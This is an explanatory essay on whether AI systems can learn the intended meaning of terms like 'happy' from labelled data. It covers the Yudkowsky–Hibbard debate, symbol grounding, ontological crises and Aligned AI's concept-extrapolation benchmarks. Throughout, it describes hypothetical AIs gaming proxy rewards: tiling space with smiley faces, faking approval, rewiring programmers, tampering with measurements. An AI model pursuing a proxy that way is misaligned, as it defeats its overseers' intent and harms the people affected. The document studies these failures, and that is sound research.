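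Yudkowsky also told a story about the US Army. He had never managed to trace it to a source, and it may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photographs of trees alone. The network also correctly classified another 100 photographs that they had kept back. But in the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The extra photographs did not reveal the mistake because they came from the same cloudy and sunny days.

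The count is correct, but it applies equally to classifiers that work. If a program gave equal weight to every rule that fits its labels, it would also misclassify half of all new cats and boats, and ordinary image classifiers do far better. The count therefore doesn't show how likely a program is to learn rule B. That depends on the program's inductive bias, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, so his case against Hibbard needs the other two premises.

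### Why the labels may leave out what matters

Yudkowsky argued that a molecular smiley face seems obviously wrong to us because we know what we want the machine to do. What counts as a smile depends on the purpose of the sorting. Someone sorting paintings, for example, would count the Mona Lisa as smiling, although she is only paint. A program given only the labels can't learn the purpose unless the examples include cases where different purposes would lead to different labels.

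Some cases are new even to the people who label the examples. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. A program that had learned the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greeks could not work out from them whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece lived in that condition, so the labellers would have had no reason to consider the question, and their answer could not have influenced any label.

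The care home could face a case like this if someone invented an implant that kept residents content all day. The staff who labelled the video clips never had to decide whether that kind of contentment counts as happiness, and labelling more clips of residents at lunch would not settle the question. If asked, the staff would probably disagree with each other, as philosophers do about the experience machine.

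The fourth premise concerns timing. While a machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. It can't yet make molecular smiley faces, so nobody can label one "not a smile". Yudkowsky (2006) argued in his first email to Hibbard that correction comes too late once the machine is a superintelligence, because the programmers' frowns count for little against a vast number of tiny smiling faces.

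A designer can label cases that she has only imagined. After reading Yudkowsky, for example, she can add molecular smiley faces to the training set, marked "not a smile". He would reply that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases that a powerful system could produce. In a 2011 paper, he also wrote that even with a million training cases, the simplest rule that fits them all might not exclude every tiny face the machine could engineer.

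Even a perfect classifier for smiles would not be enough. Yudkowsky supposed that Hibbard had taught the machine a concept covering every facial expression he would call a smile and nothing else. A superintelligence could then wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. The classifier would be correct to count these as real smiles on human faces, so the failure would come from using smiles as a proxy for happiness.

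### Would a superintelligence make such a crude mistake?

Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, protested that he had never proposed using neural networks like the Army's. He wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will be able to build systems that recognize human expressions more accurately than we do and "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley faces. In a summary of the debate, Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human one. He pointed out that people could train even simple neural networks to tell the two apart.

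Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell them apart. A program can tell two images apart just by comparing their pixels. Classifying images also requires deciding which differences matter, and the images don't contain that information. Even a neural network the size of a planet would have learned to recognise clouds from the Army's photographs. If the Army had wanted a weather detector, it could have used the same photographs and labels, and a network that learned to find tanks would have seemed stupid.

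He also thought Hibbard was imagining a mind inside the machine that would read its program, notice the programmers' mistake and correct it. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. If the code gives a high value to molecular smiley faces, the machine has no other values by which to reject them.

In a later email, Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than his own and gave a stronger argument. He argued that people constantly rely on shared classifications to understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for classifications that people agree with. People will differ on borderline cases, but nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being.

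Hibbard had already changed his proposal along these lines in 2004. He proposed replacing the fixed, hard-wired classifier with two learning processes that run together. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded by human happiness as the first process recognises it. He no longer supported hard-wired recognition and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper.

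Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions, because the machine now has to learn what counts as agreement, which raises the same difficulty one step earlier. It might fill space with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead of tiny smiling faces. In *Magical Categories* he imagined a machine that mass-produces things resembling programmers who say that hydrogen atoms are happiness. The machine uses hydrogen atoms because they are easy to make.

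Hibbard's second argument is better than his first. Greater intelligence alone doesn't move a boundary to where people want it, but rewarding a machine for matching human judgement gives it a reason to use its intelligence to find that boundary. This reward also lets people judge new cases as they come up, which partly answers the objection about timing. For this to work, the machine has to describe each new case to real people before acting on it, and it must not be able to get the same reward by faking their approval. Hibbard did not explain how to ensure either. People also disagree about the contentment implant, so consensus can't settle that case.

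### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, took Hibbard's side and tried to turn the complaint about contradictory assumptions into a general argument. His paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) is named after a scenario in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip. He argued that no coherent superintelligence could behave this way.

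Loosemore wrote that any superintelligence would know that it makes mistakes. Many of its abstract terms have no clear reference in the world, its knowledge may be out of date, and it has to cut its searches short when it runs out of time or memory. Suppose it concludes that the dopamine drip is the best way to make people happy, and the programmers reply that a flawed design would produce exactly this kind of error. In the standard scenario, the machine carries on anyway. According to Loosemore, it can do so only if it treats its own conclusions as beyond question, which he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". But this contradicts its knowledge that its reasoning is fallible, and he thought that such a machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to remove it.

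Loosemore blamed the scenarios on an old picture of AI, in which a program derives its actions from goals written as sentences in a formal language. He preferred a design he called swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints as well as they can. Such a system can't be ruined by a single mistake, because its definition of happiness doesn't rest on any one sentence. He counted the roughly seven billion people alive as working examples of this design, and he counted no working examples of the older one.

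He also discussed a safeguard that Yudkowsky had considered, in which part of the program checks with the programmers whether a plan is what they meant. Yudkowsky had warned that a program told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so better by rewiring their brains than by changing the code. Loosemore found this odd because he saw no reason why a machine that has to check with the programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before asking.

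The two men had different instructions in mind. "Ask before you act" forbids rewiring the programmers without asking them first, but "Maximise their satisfaction" doesn't. Loosemore's objection works if the programmers have managed to build in the first instruction so that "ask" means what they intend.

His main argument has a similar gap. A machine may be wrong about facts, and it may also have a goal that its programmers didn't intend. Suppose the care-home system maximises the stored happiness score, and the manager tells it that she wanted the residents to have good lives. The system learns a fact about the manager, but it will change its plans only if its goal already gives weight to what she wanted, or if the news affects the expected score, for instance because she might switch it off. It can treat its reasoning as fallible and still pursue the score without contradicting itself.

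Loosemore's argument does apply to a system whose goal is to do what its programmers meant, because such a system would have to take their protests as strong evidence that its plan was wrong. His point about design also holds up fairly well. Today's language models (programs trained to predict and produce text) are networks of many interacting elements, and they interpret a request using a great deal of context. They resemble his swarm more than a logic engine working from a few sentences. But a designer can still use such a network to compute a single score and then set another program to maximise it.

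### What language models have learned

Readers who reread *Magical Categories* in the 2020s noticed that some of its examples had dated. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of training a neural network to play chess from winning and losing games. Today Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluates positions with a neural network. One reader asked a language model about molecular smiley faces, and it rejected them. These critics conclude that the counting argument predicted poor generalisation and was wrong, or at least irrelevant, because neural networks have much more helpful inductive biases than Yudkowsky expected.

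Chess is an easier case, because the rules define a win. If a network overrates a position, the program loses games and its programmers find out. Programmers have no such final result to show them whether a resident is happy.

Defenders of Yudkowsky reply to the language-model example that developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers. A model whose only goal was high ratings would also say that molecular smiley faces are bad, because raters prefer that answer. The answer shows what the model has learned about people's views, but not what it would do if it had the power to make tiny faces. The critics can fairly respond that the model must have learned the ordinary concept of happiness to predict the raters' views, which is more than the counting argument would lead anyone to expect.

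Matthew Barnett built a more careful argument on this. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separated three things that an AI system might have:

- **Understanding:** the system knows what people value, perhaps in a form that nobody else can use.
- **A usable value function:** people can give the system a description of an outcome and get back a judgement of how good it is.
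- **Motivation:** the system acts to bring about what people value.

Barnett agreed that MIRI's researchers had never expected a superintelligence to lack understanding, but argued that they had expected the second to be difficult, as well as the third. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares explained that one difficulty was that the objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He called the scene a fairly realistic depiction of AI.

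Barnett wrote that by 2023 OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, at least when they were described in text, and that it generally did what users intended. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model that also took in images whether an outcome was good, and use its answer as an adequate value function. He thought it would be enough for the model to judge outcomes as well as a human, because Yudkowsky's own essays had presented the problem as capturing the judgements an ordinary person would make. This would still leave the problem of motivating an AI to act on those judgements.

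Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had always distinguished predicting human judgements from preferring what humans prefer. He had expected a superintelligence to be good at prediction. He thought the complexity of human values made it harder to give a system human preferences, because there was more to transfer. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might well need bearings, but progress on bearings is no reason to expect that anyone will build the machine.

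An old MIRI research agenda, which Barnett quotes, illustrates the distinction with contraception. People can learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction and still use contraceptives.

Another commenter objected that a program that called GPT-4 for a verdict was like one that dialled a random phone number and asked the stranger who answered what was good. The second program would also be very short, but nobody would think it had solved the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger knows little about the decision and is too slow to consult about every step, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision and have access to all of its information.

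Even so, a system that knows human values well may be no more likely to adopt them as its goal. One commenter explained this by how much information it takes to specify a goal, given what the system already knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "human welfare" takes 1,000 bits to specify and "high ratings" takes 990, and that each extra bit halves the chance that training produces that goal. Training is then 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as likely to produce the goal of high ratings. Learning more about the world might reduce the two goals to 30 and 20 bits. Human welfare would then be far easier to specify, but the ratio would stay the same. Greater knowledge would make human welfare relatively more likely only if it narrowed the 10-bit gap, which it wouldn't necessarily do.

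Some critics reject the debate's distinction between knowing and caring. They ask what evidence shows that a model merely predicts human judgements if it reliably acts on them. One of them also asked what it would mean for that claim to be true or false. Vojta Kovarik, who sympathised with MIRI, took a middle position. He thought that current language models do care about our preferences in some sense, and that the real question is whether this will persist in new situations and under much stronger optimization. That question is easier to test than whether a model "really" cares.

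This change means that the care home's designer no longer has to rely on a classifier trained only on a few thousand labelled clips. She could start from a language model trained on a great deal of text about loneliness, dementia and polite smiles. Developers already build reward models by training a language model further on human ratings, so the reward model starts with what the language model has learned. A designer can now name the concept she wants, and a model can often apply it sensibly. This weakens the first two premises of Yudkowsky's argument considerably, but it weakens the fourth less.

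A related dispute, again about faces, followed Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Critics of Yudkowsky observed that neural networks had learned to generate convincing human faces, despite their complexity. Defenders replied that an image generator produces typical faces, while a maximiser searches for whatever gets the highest score. When researchers have altered images to maximise a network's response, the results have often been strange and distorted.

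The same difference applies to a learned measure of happiness, which is why the AI Safety Book's artificial conscience works less well against a wider search. If a classifier is wrong about 0.1% of situations, a search through a million of them will include about a thousand errors, and the search is more likely to select the situations that the classifier overrates.

### Testing learned predictors

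Researchers have trained models to predict how good or bad people will find an experience. In 2022 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected more than 60,000 videos and people's reactions to them. For some videos, models had to predict the mix of emotions viewers would report. For others, they had to predict which of two videos viewers would find more pleasant, so that many comparisons could place videos on a single scale. The wellbeing functions in the AI Safety Book make similar predictions about written scenarios.

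These programs predict how a viewer or reader will react, which is only one part of the welfare a designer might care about. A video of someone falling over can please its viewers without helping the person who fell. Researchers also usually test such programs on examples collected in the same way as the training data, as in the tank story. A good result then shows that a program has learned something that works on examples collected that way, which might be happiness or something that usually accompanies it.

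To find out which, a researcher can train a program on examples where two features always occur together, then test it on examples where they occur separately. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models, though it tested moral values in general, not predictions of wellbeing. In its example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. By coincidence, all of these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned the patient's preference will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned the coincidence will recommend family doctors.

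In the experiment, a model read a list of a user's choices between two AI tools. The user always preferred the tool with a certain value and a certain superficial feature. In one case, the preferred legal tool avoided harm to people and adapted to its users, while the other corrected past errors and always behaved the same way. The model then had to predict the user's next choice with the features swapped, so that one tool avoided harm but always behaved the same way, and the other corrected errors and adapted to its users.

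The researchers used eleven values, including justice, loyalty to promises and respect for tradition, and twenty superficial preferences, such as formal or informal address. They combined these into 400 cases across eight areas, including healthcare, law and education. Each model answered ten questions per case after seeing 5, 20 or 40 of the user's earlier choices, making 12,000 questions in all.

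The nine models, all from OpenAI, Google and Meta and available by early 2025, followed the value in only 30% of their answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They usually followed the superficial feature, and all nine scored below chance. Seeing 40 earlier choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The rate varied by value, reaching 51% for tradition.

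Ashkinaze and colleagues then tried telling the models explicitly to follow the underlying value, but this raised the rate to only 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the superficial features. The models matched values to options accurately when the researchers told them which value each option represented, so their difficulty was in working out which value lay behind a list of choices.

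This resembles Yudkowsky's two datasets, with "avoids harm" and "adapts to its users" in place of his two rules for a smile. The score is hard to interpret because both rules fit the user's earlier choices perfectly, so those choices can't show which one the user was following. The researchers count the value as the right answer because they think values matter more, but they acknowledge that it isn't always reasonable for a model to predict the choice that fits the value. In one of their checks, people who already knew a user's value correctly predicted 91% of the user's choices, but that doesn't show how well people would do on the ambiguous task.

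The test also covered only models that learned from examples in a prompt, not models retrained on the user's choices. Newer models may do better. The test deliberately used a worst case, in which the value and the feature always appeared together. A real user would sometimes choose a tool that was formal but unfair, or fair but informal.

Still, the result suggests that the care home's designer should not rely on labelled clips alone. If nearly all the clips labelled "happy" show residents laughing in the day room, a model might learn to reward laughter, or being in the day room. She could describe in words what she means by a good life and add clips that separate happiness from these features, such as one of a resident reading contentedly alone or another of a resident laughing out of embarrassment. Each such clip rules out one wrong rule, but only if she has thought of that rule.

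## Symbol grounding: tying "happy" to people in the world

The care home's designer could define happiness correctly and still fail. Suppose she writes a definition that every philosopher accepts, and the system uses it to score "happy residents". The definition contains other words, such as "resident" and "enjoys", and the system has to determine from the cameras when each one applies. If the television in the day room shows a comedy and the system classifies the laughing studio audience as residents, the stored reward goes up. The definition doesn't make strangers on television happy residents, but the system has tied the term to them, so the term is ungrounded.

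A badly defined term causes errors even when the system perceives everything correctly. The designer can check for this by describing a case in full and applying the definition to the description. A definition that counts every smile as happiness gives the wrong answer about a miserable resident who smiles politely at the nurse, however carefully the designer describes her. A good definition correctly excludes "a stranger laughing on television", so if the system counts the stranger anyway, the fault must be in how it applies the definition to camera images. Better software could fix that error, but a system with the first definition would keep counting polite smiles until someone changed the definition.

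### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything to the program itself. He meant programs that rearrange symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. A programmer may read the symbol HAPPY as happiness, but the program would run the same way if she replaced it everywhere with QX7. The symbol's meaning is in her head, just as the meaning of the words in a book is in the reader's head.

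Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each entry leads only to more Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher it, as scholars have done with some ancient scripts, because she knows what people tend to write about. Harnad thought that someone with no first language could never do it. Similarly, even a perfect definition of "happy resident" only connects the phrase to other words.

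The usual reply was that a program's symbols get their meaning once engineers connect it to the world in the right way, for instance with cameras. Harnad objected that this skips the hard part, which is picking out what the symbols refer to. He proposed building symbols up from sensory input. A system would first store copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors, which is enough to judge whether two things look alike. It would then learn which features reliably separate the members of a category, such as horses, from things it might confuse with them. Finally, it would name the category and combine names into definitions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z". He suggested neural networks as a natural way to learn the features.

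Hibbard's face-reading machines would fit Harnad's account quite well, because they would tie "happy" to features that distinguish happy faces from unhappy ones. But the faces in the comedy audience have those features too. Harnad's account explains how a symbol can become attached to something outside the program, but a designer also needs to know whether that is the thing she meant.

### Testing whether a symbol is grounded

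Armstrong proposed measuring whether a symbol is grounded. A variable inside the system is well grounded in a set of situations if, in those situations, it varies with the thing it supposedly names, so that knowing the variable leaves little uncertainty about the thing.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a resident is happy half the time, there is one bit of uncertainty about her before anyone looks at the score. A score that is right 90% of the time, for happy and unhappy moments alike, leaves 0.47 bits. One that is right half the time leaves the whole bit. The measure doesn't depend on whether a high score means happy or unhappy. A score that was high exactly when the resident was unhappy would leave no uncertainty, just like a perfectly accurate one, but using it as a reward would reward making her unhappy.

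Whether a symbol counts as grounded depends heavily on which situations the test includes. In a laboratory, a thermostat's internal reading follows the temperature closely. In a house, somebody may leave its thermometer in the sun, which makes the reading wrong. If somebody swaps the wire that leads into the thermostat, the reading follows the current in the new wire instead of the temperature. Armstrong concluded that the thermostat is better described as measuring current. A person would move the thermometer into the shade, so her idea of the temperature stays accurate in more situations than the thermostat's reading does, though a clever enough adversary could still fool her.

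Armstrong's other example, a network trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs, resembles the Army's tank detector. The network's output could mean either "cat" or "black" until someone shows it a white cat.

A later article, Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, restates the test as a relation between two agents, A and B. B has a concept of its own, such as the number of people in a room, and an interpretation of one of A's internal features. B counts A's feature as perfectly grounded if, for every value n and everything B might have observed,

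P(A's feature = n) = P(B's own concept = n)

where both probabilities are B's. This means that B would always adopt A's estimate as its own, which is far too much to ask. If A is in the room and B is outside, B should trust A's count, and if they change places, B should trust its own. Armstrong therefore replaced the question of whether a symbol is grounded with the question of what it is grounded as, and in which contexts. The care home's designer might trust the system's "happy" in the day room by daylight and ignore it at night.

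B can also find a well-grounded concept that A doesn't use. Armstrong imagined someone who feels fear and disgust together only when she is cold. An observer can label the combination "cold" and use it to predict the temperature, even though she has no concept of cold herself. Similarly, an engineer might find a pattern inside the care-home system that closely tracks the residents' happiness, even though the reward depends on something else.

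### Words learned from text

Researchers disagree about whether words are grounded in language models, which learn mainly from text. A model that has seen only text seems to be in much the same position as Harnad's learner with the dictionary. Armstrong gave a reason to think this position is less hopeless than it looks. An encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read, would be useless on its own, but a short text in both Linear A and English would make all of it readable. A short text is enough because the encyclopaedia's author knew the world. If a random process had produced the pages, the bilingual text would have to contain nearly all the information itself.

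Patterns in a text can also give some evidence of what its words mean. Suppose "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and "snark" probably means fur. If "snark" nearly always appears with "gavagai", then "gavagai" more likely means a rabbit, though it could still mean a cooked meal.

Armstrong still thought in 2020 that the symbols of the GPT models were almost certainly ungrounded. A model can write like a person by learning how people write, without learning the physics and biology behind what they write about. Training would push it towards a deeper model of the world only if the deeper model performed significantly better and the first steps towards it already improved performance. He therefore expected these models to level off near the best human ability, and suggested giving one all the physics papers up to 1904 to see whether it would come up with relativity. His argument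 concerned models that weren't under pressure to develop a deeper model of the world. He counted reinforcement learning and human rankings of a model's answers as sources of such pressure. Developers now use both, so the abilities of current models don't test his argument directly.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each encodes the broad concept of an emotion and generalises across contexts and the behaviours it might be linked to. This is the kind of regularity Armstrong's test checks for, but the representations track the emotion relevant at a given point in a conversation. Whether they would also track the feelings of a person in the world depends on how well something else describes that person in words.

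In 2026 Armstrong tested Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, for this weakness. According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the scene as Diogenes gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model replied that the fellow was clearly human. Its reply mentioned the resemblance to the story and even recommended using a chicken, but did not raise the possibility that the fellow was one.

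One reader thought the test unfair because an onlooker would see the whole scene, while the model had only a few words. Armstrong granted that a program trained to describe scenes could solve this case, but he expected it to fail on others. The test was also a single informal trial. Still, the model applied "human" sensibly to the description it had, and in doing so labeled a chicken as human. A care-home system that scores written reports of what the cameras see could fail in the same way.

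### When the model of the world changes

A term can also lose its grounding after a designer has grounded it correctly. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all.

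Defining the goal by the agent's inputs avoids the problem, since the set of possible inputs stays the same. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the outside world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. Computing rewards from a system's beliefs avoids relying on the raw signal, but the beliefs have to be about the right things.

He proposed translating the goal from the old model to the new one. One map takes each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, with probabilities, and the new state gets the average value of the old states it maps to. A second map goes the other way. A search program looks for maps such that translating a state into the other model, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the result back gives nearly the same answer as predicting it directly. The two models should also predict similar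 sensor readings.

De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to be at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. The best map matched the two leftmost positions in the new corridor to the two leftmost in the old one, and did the same for the two rightmost. It split the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third positions. The agent's goal therefore moved to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. If the goal had been the second position from the left, the same map would have given the new second position a value of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

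This is a neat result for a very small world. Ten runs of the search found several different solutions, though. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The method also matches states by how they behave and what the sensors report, so a robot that moved and smiled like a resident in front of the cameras would match the old state "happy resident" about as well as the resident does.

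"Human" is harder to translate than a position in a corridor. Armstrong thinks any physical definition of a human being would be open to dispute, and that people manage without one because they roughly agree about ordinary cases. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he said human rights had been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is fairly clear. He said some of the biggest fights are over unclear cases, such as embryos and fetuses, and that there would be more if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive. He suggested that people could draw the boundary widely or avoid creating borderline cases.

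Suppose the care home buys a program that imitates a dead resident's voice to comfort his widow. The system rewarded for human happiness first learned to recognise residents by their faces and voices, and later comes to model people as brains and bodies. If it classifies the imitation as a person whose happiness counts, running thousands of cheerful imitations might be the easiest way to raise its reward. If it counts only bodies with a certain brain activity, it might leave out a resident with severe brain damage. Physicists could drop the ether when it no longer fitted their theories, but this system has to put something in the place of "human", and no experiment can determine which candidate is right.

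Armstrong calls the breakdown of old concepts "model splintering", and extending them sensibly to the new situation "concept extrapolation". The change can be as small as a car in a new colour or as large as a new physics. Sometimes a concept has one obvious successor and sometimes it has several. The old idea of heat led both to the physicist's temperature and to the study of what makes people feel hot. The two can differ, as when a person with a fever has a high temperature but feels cold.

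### Happy people or videos of happy people

Armstrong applied the idea to a system that learns from videos of happy humans. The videos support at least two rewards:

- **R1:** more happy humans.
- **R2:** more videos of happy humans.

R2 resembles Yudkowsky's molecular smiley face, but with films instead of tiny pictures. It also fits the training data better than R1. Suppose the system sees 1,000 videos marked as good, and ten of them show miserable actors pretending to be happy. R2 accounts for all 1,000 videos, while R1 accounts for only 990. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong accepted that an interpretation like R2 always fits best, because it describes exactly what the system received.

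He also argued that a system with a good model of the world should find R1 without much trouble. Its model would already include people outside the videos who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad. Fitting the data to their happiness is much easier than fitting it to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He called this a strong belief that he hadn't proved. If he is right, a designer could get R1 by ruling out R2 and taking the next candidate, without defining happiness in detail.

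One of his readers suggested building in a preference for R1. The system would treat a smile as evidence of whatever caused it, and value the cause. This requires a model of how feelings produce expressions, whereas most classifiers map images directly to scores.

### Keeping both rewards

Armstrong's own fix keeps both candidates, without making the system choose between them, and gives each diminishing returns, so every additional video adds less than the one before. He expected such a system might fill the universe with videos but would also make people happy.

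Whether it does depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose a system has 100 units of resources, and a unit spent on people makes one person happy while a unit spent on videos makes 100 videos. If it spends x units on people, there will be x happy people and 100(100 − x) videos. Different ways of combining the two counts give very different results:

| What the system maximises | Units for people | Happy people | Videos |
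|---|---|---|---|
| people + videos | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| √people + √videos | about 1 | about 1 | about 9,900 |
| log(people) + log(videos) | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |

With square roots, spending nothing on people scores 0 + √10,000 = 100, spending one unit scores 1 + √9,900 = 100.5, and spending 50 scores only about 77.8. The score is highest when people get 100/101 of a unit. If a unit made a million videos, they would get about a ten-thousandth of a unit. Square roots have diminishing returns, but they protect people very little when each unit makes many videos.

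With logarithms, the total is log(x) + log(100 − x) + log(100). The last term is fixed, so it makes no difference that videos take few resources to make, and the system splits its resources equally between people and videos. It also always devotes some resources to people, because the logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero.

The equal split depends on there being two candidates. If nine of ten candidates reward some kind of recording and one rewards happy people, adding ten logarithms gives people 10 units. A reader objected similarly that in a detailed model of the world, the possible rewards multiply so fast that happy humans would get very little weight. Another replied that the versions of "happy humans" multiply too. Under the logarithmic rule, the result for people depends on the share of the total weight that goes to rewards that are good for them.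 If the system weights each candidate by how well it fits the data, R2 will usually get more weight than R1.

Even an equal split can serve people badly. A care home that spent half its budget on videos would have to dismiss many nurses. Armstrong's hope makes more sense for a system so powerful that half its resources would be plenty for everyone.

Candidates that directly oppose each other cause a different problem. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, gave the example of wanting a high bank balance. This could mean that he will always want a high balance, or that he will want a low one after a certain date. After that date, any gain on one reading is an equal loss on the other, so no compromise is good on both. Armstrong replied that the system should ignore such reversals unless something in Filan's behaviour points to one. He agreed that the method fails for truly opposed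 values, for instance when one candidate rewards extreme suffering. He called adding logarithms a placeholder for a better method.

The repair can't help if R1 itself is wrong. "More happy humans" could mean making existing people happier or creating more people, which again raises the choice between average and total happiness.

### Finding the candidates in labelled images

A system can keep both candidate rewards only if it has identified both. Armstrong's toy example uses photographs of smiling people with the word "happy" written across them, and of unsmiling people with the word "sad". A system learns to get reward for the "happy" images and later gains the ability to change the text, which lets it write "happy" across a miserable face. The expression and the text always matched in training, so the system had no reason to distinguish them. Once they can differ, it should produce a candidate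 reward for each and ask people which one they meant.

It isn't obvious that there are exactly two features. Armstrong found the same question in images of one handwritten digit above another, where both are zeros or both are ones. People see an upper digit and a lower digit, but any single curve of either digit would also be enough to sort the images. The new images determine which features are worth separating. If they show a zero above a one, it is worth separating the upper digit from the lower one. If they show half of one digit joined to half of another, other features are worth separating.

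In 2022 Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong works, released a set of images called HappyFaces to test this. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry the word HAPPY and unsmiling faces the word SAD. A second, unlabelled set can include all four combinations of expression and word. A program has to use both sets to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the text. Aligned AI tests the classifiers on equal numbers of each combination.

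Two classifiers that both read the text would average 75%, because the text is always right for one task and right half the time for the other. Only scores above 75% are therefore meaningful. The task is easier when more of the unlabelled images are mismatched, such as a smiling face marked SAD. The company's method averaged 92.5% when 10% of the images were mismatched, and 90.3% across mismatch rates from 0% to 30%. An earlier method, DivDis, works best when about half the images are mismatched.

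The program scores well with few mismatches, but it has to see those mismatches first. One critic thought the benchmark was closer to sorting images into groups than to coping with something new. A care-home system that encounters a contentment implant for the first time has no group of such examples to sort. The company wanted a system to recognise the ambiguity from a single image, or even from one it has only predicted, and the benchmark doesn't measure that.

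### From images to actions

The company's next test involved actions. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used a simple platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. An agent trained in the ordinary way reached it in 59.1% of 50,000 new levels, barely more than the 55.5% for a program that moved right at random. The agent often ran past the coin and jumped against the right-hand wall.

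A second agent explored 50 of the changed levels without receiving any reward. Aligned AI's ACE algorithm compared what the agent saw with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for going right. An agent that maximised the average of the two rewards reached the coin in 65.4% of levels. When a person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the coin reward, the agent reached the coin in 71.7%.

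This is the closest experiment to Armstrong's repair, and keeping both rewards did help. But the agent took a plain average of the two, without diminishing returns. In this game, the agent can also collect the coin and still go right afterwards, whereas happy people and videos compete for the same resources. The single human answer added another six percentage points, which suggests that asking a person helps more than keeping both rewards when someone is available to ask.

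*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the method in which two classifiers learn from the same labelled examples. The program then finds the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those. Someone has to set the minimum share of unlabelled examples on which they should disagree. With a minimum of 10% and 1,000 images, the program might choose 50 for the first classifier to accept and the second to reject, and another 50 for the reverse. The classifiers are free to agree on the rest.

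In one set of bird photographs, water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. Ordinary training identified 84.7% of the birds correctly overall, but only 51.1% in the hardest combination of bird and background. ACE with a minimum disagreement rate of 50% raised these figures to 92.8% and 70.9%. With a minimum of 10%, its accuracy on the hardest combination was only 53.9%. Across six other sets of images and texts, ACE also did poorly when the minimum was higher than the true rate of disagreement.

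Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on a problem much like the choice between R1 and R2. A model predicts whether several measurements will show a good outcome, but an agent has sometimes tampered with them to hide a bad one. The task is to tell real good outcomes from faked ones. ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on one of two datasets, but a method that looked directly for evidence of tampering did better on both. ACE used only the measurements known to be free of tampering, so it might still work against an agent that never leaves traces of a failed attempt at tampering.

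The method can also fail if the two classifiers learn to differ over a feature irrelevant to the task while both still fit the labelled examples. In the care home, one might follow smiles and the other the colour of the curtains, and the designer could choose between them without learning whether either follows happiness.

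## Reward tampering and machine wireheading

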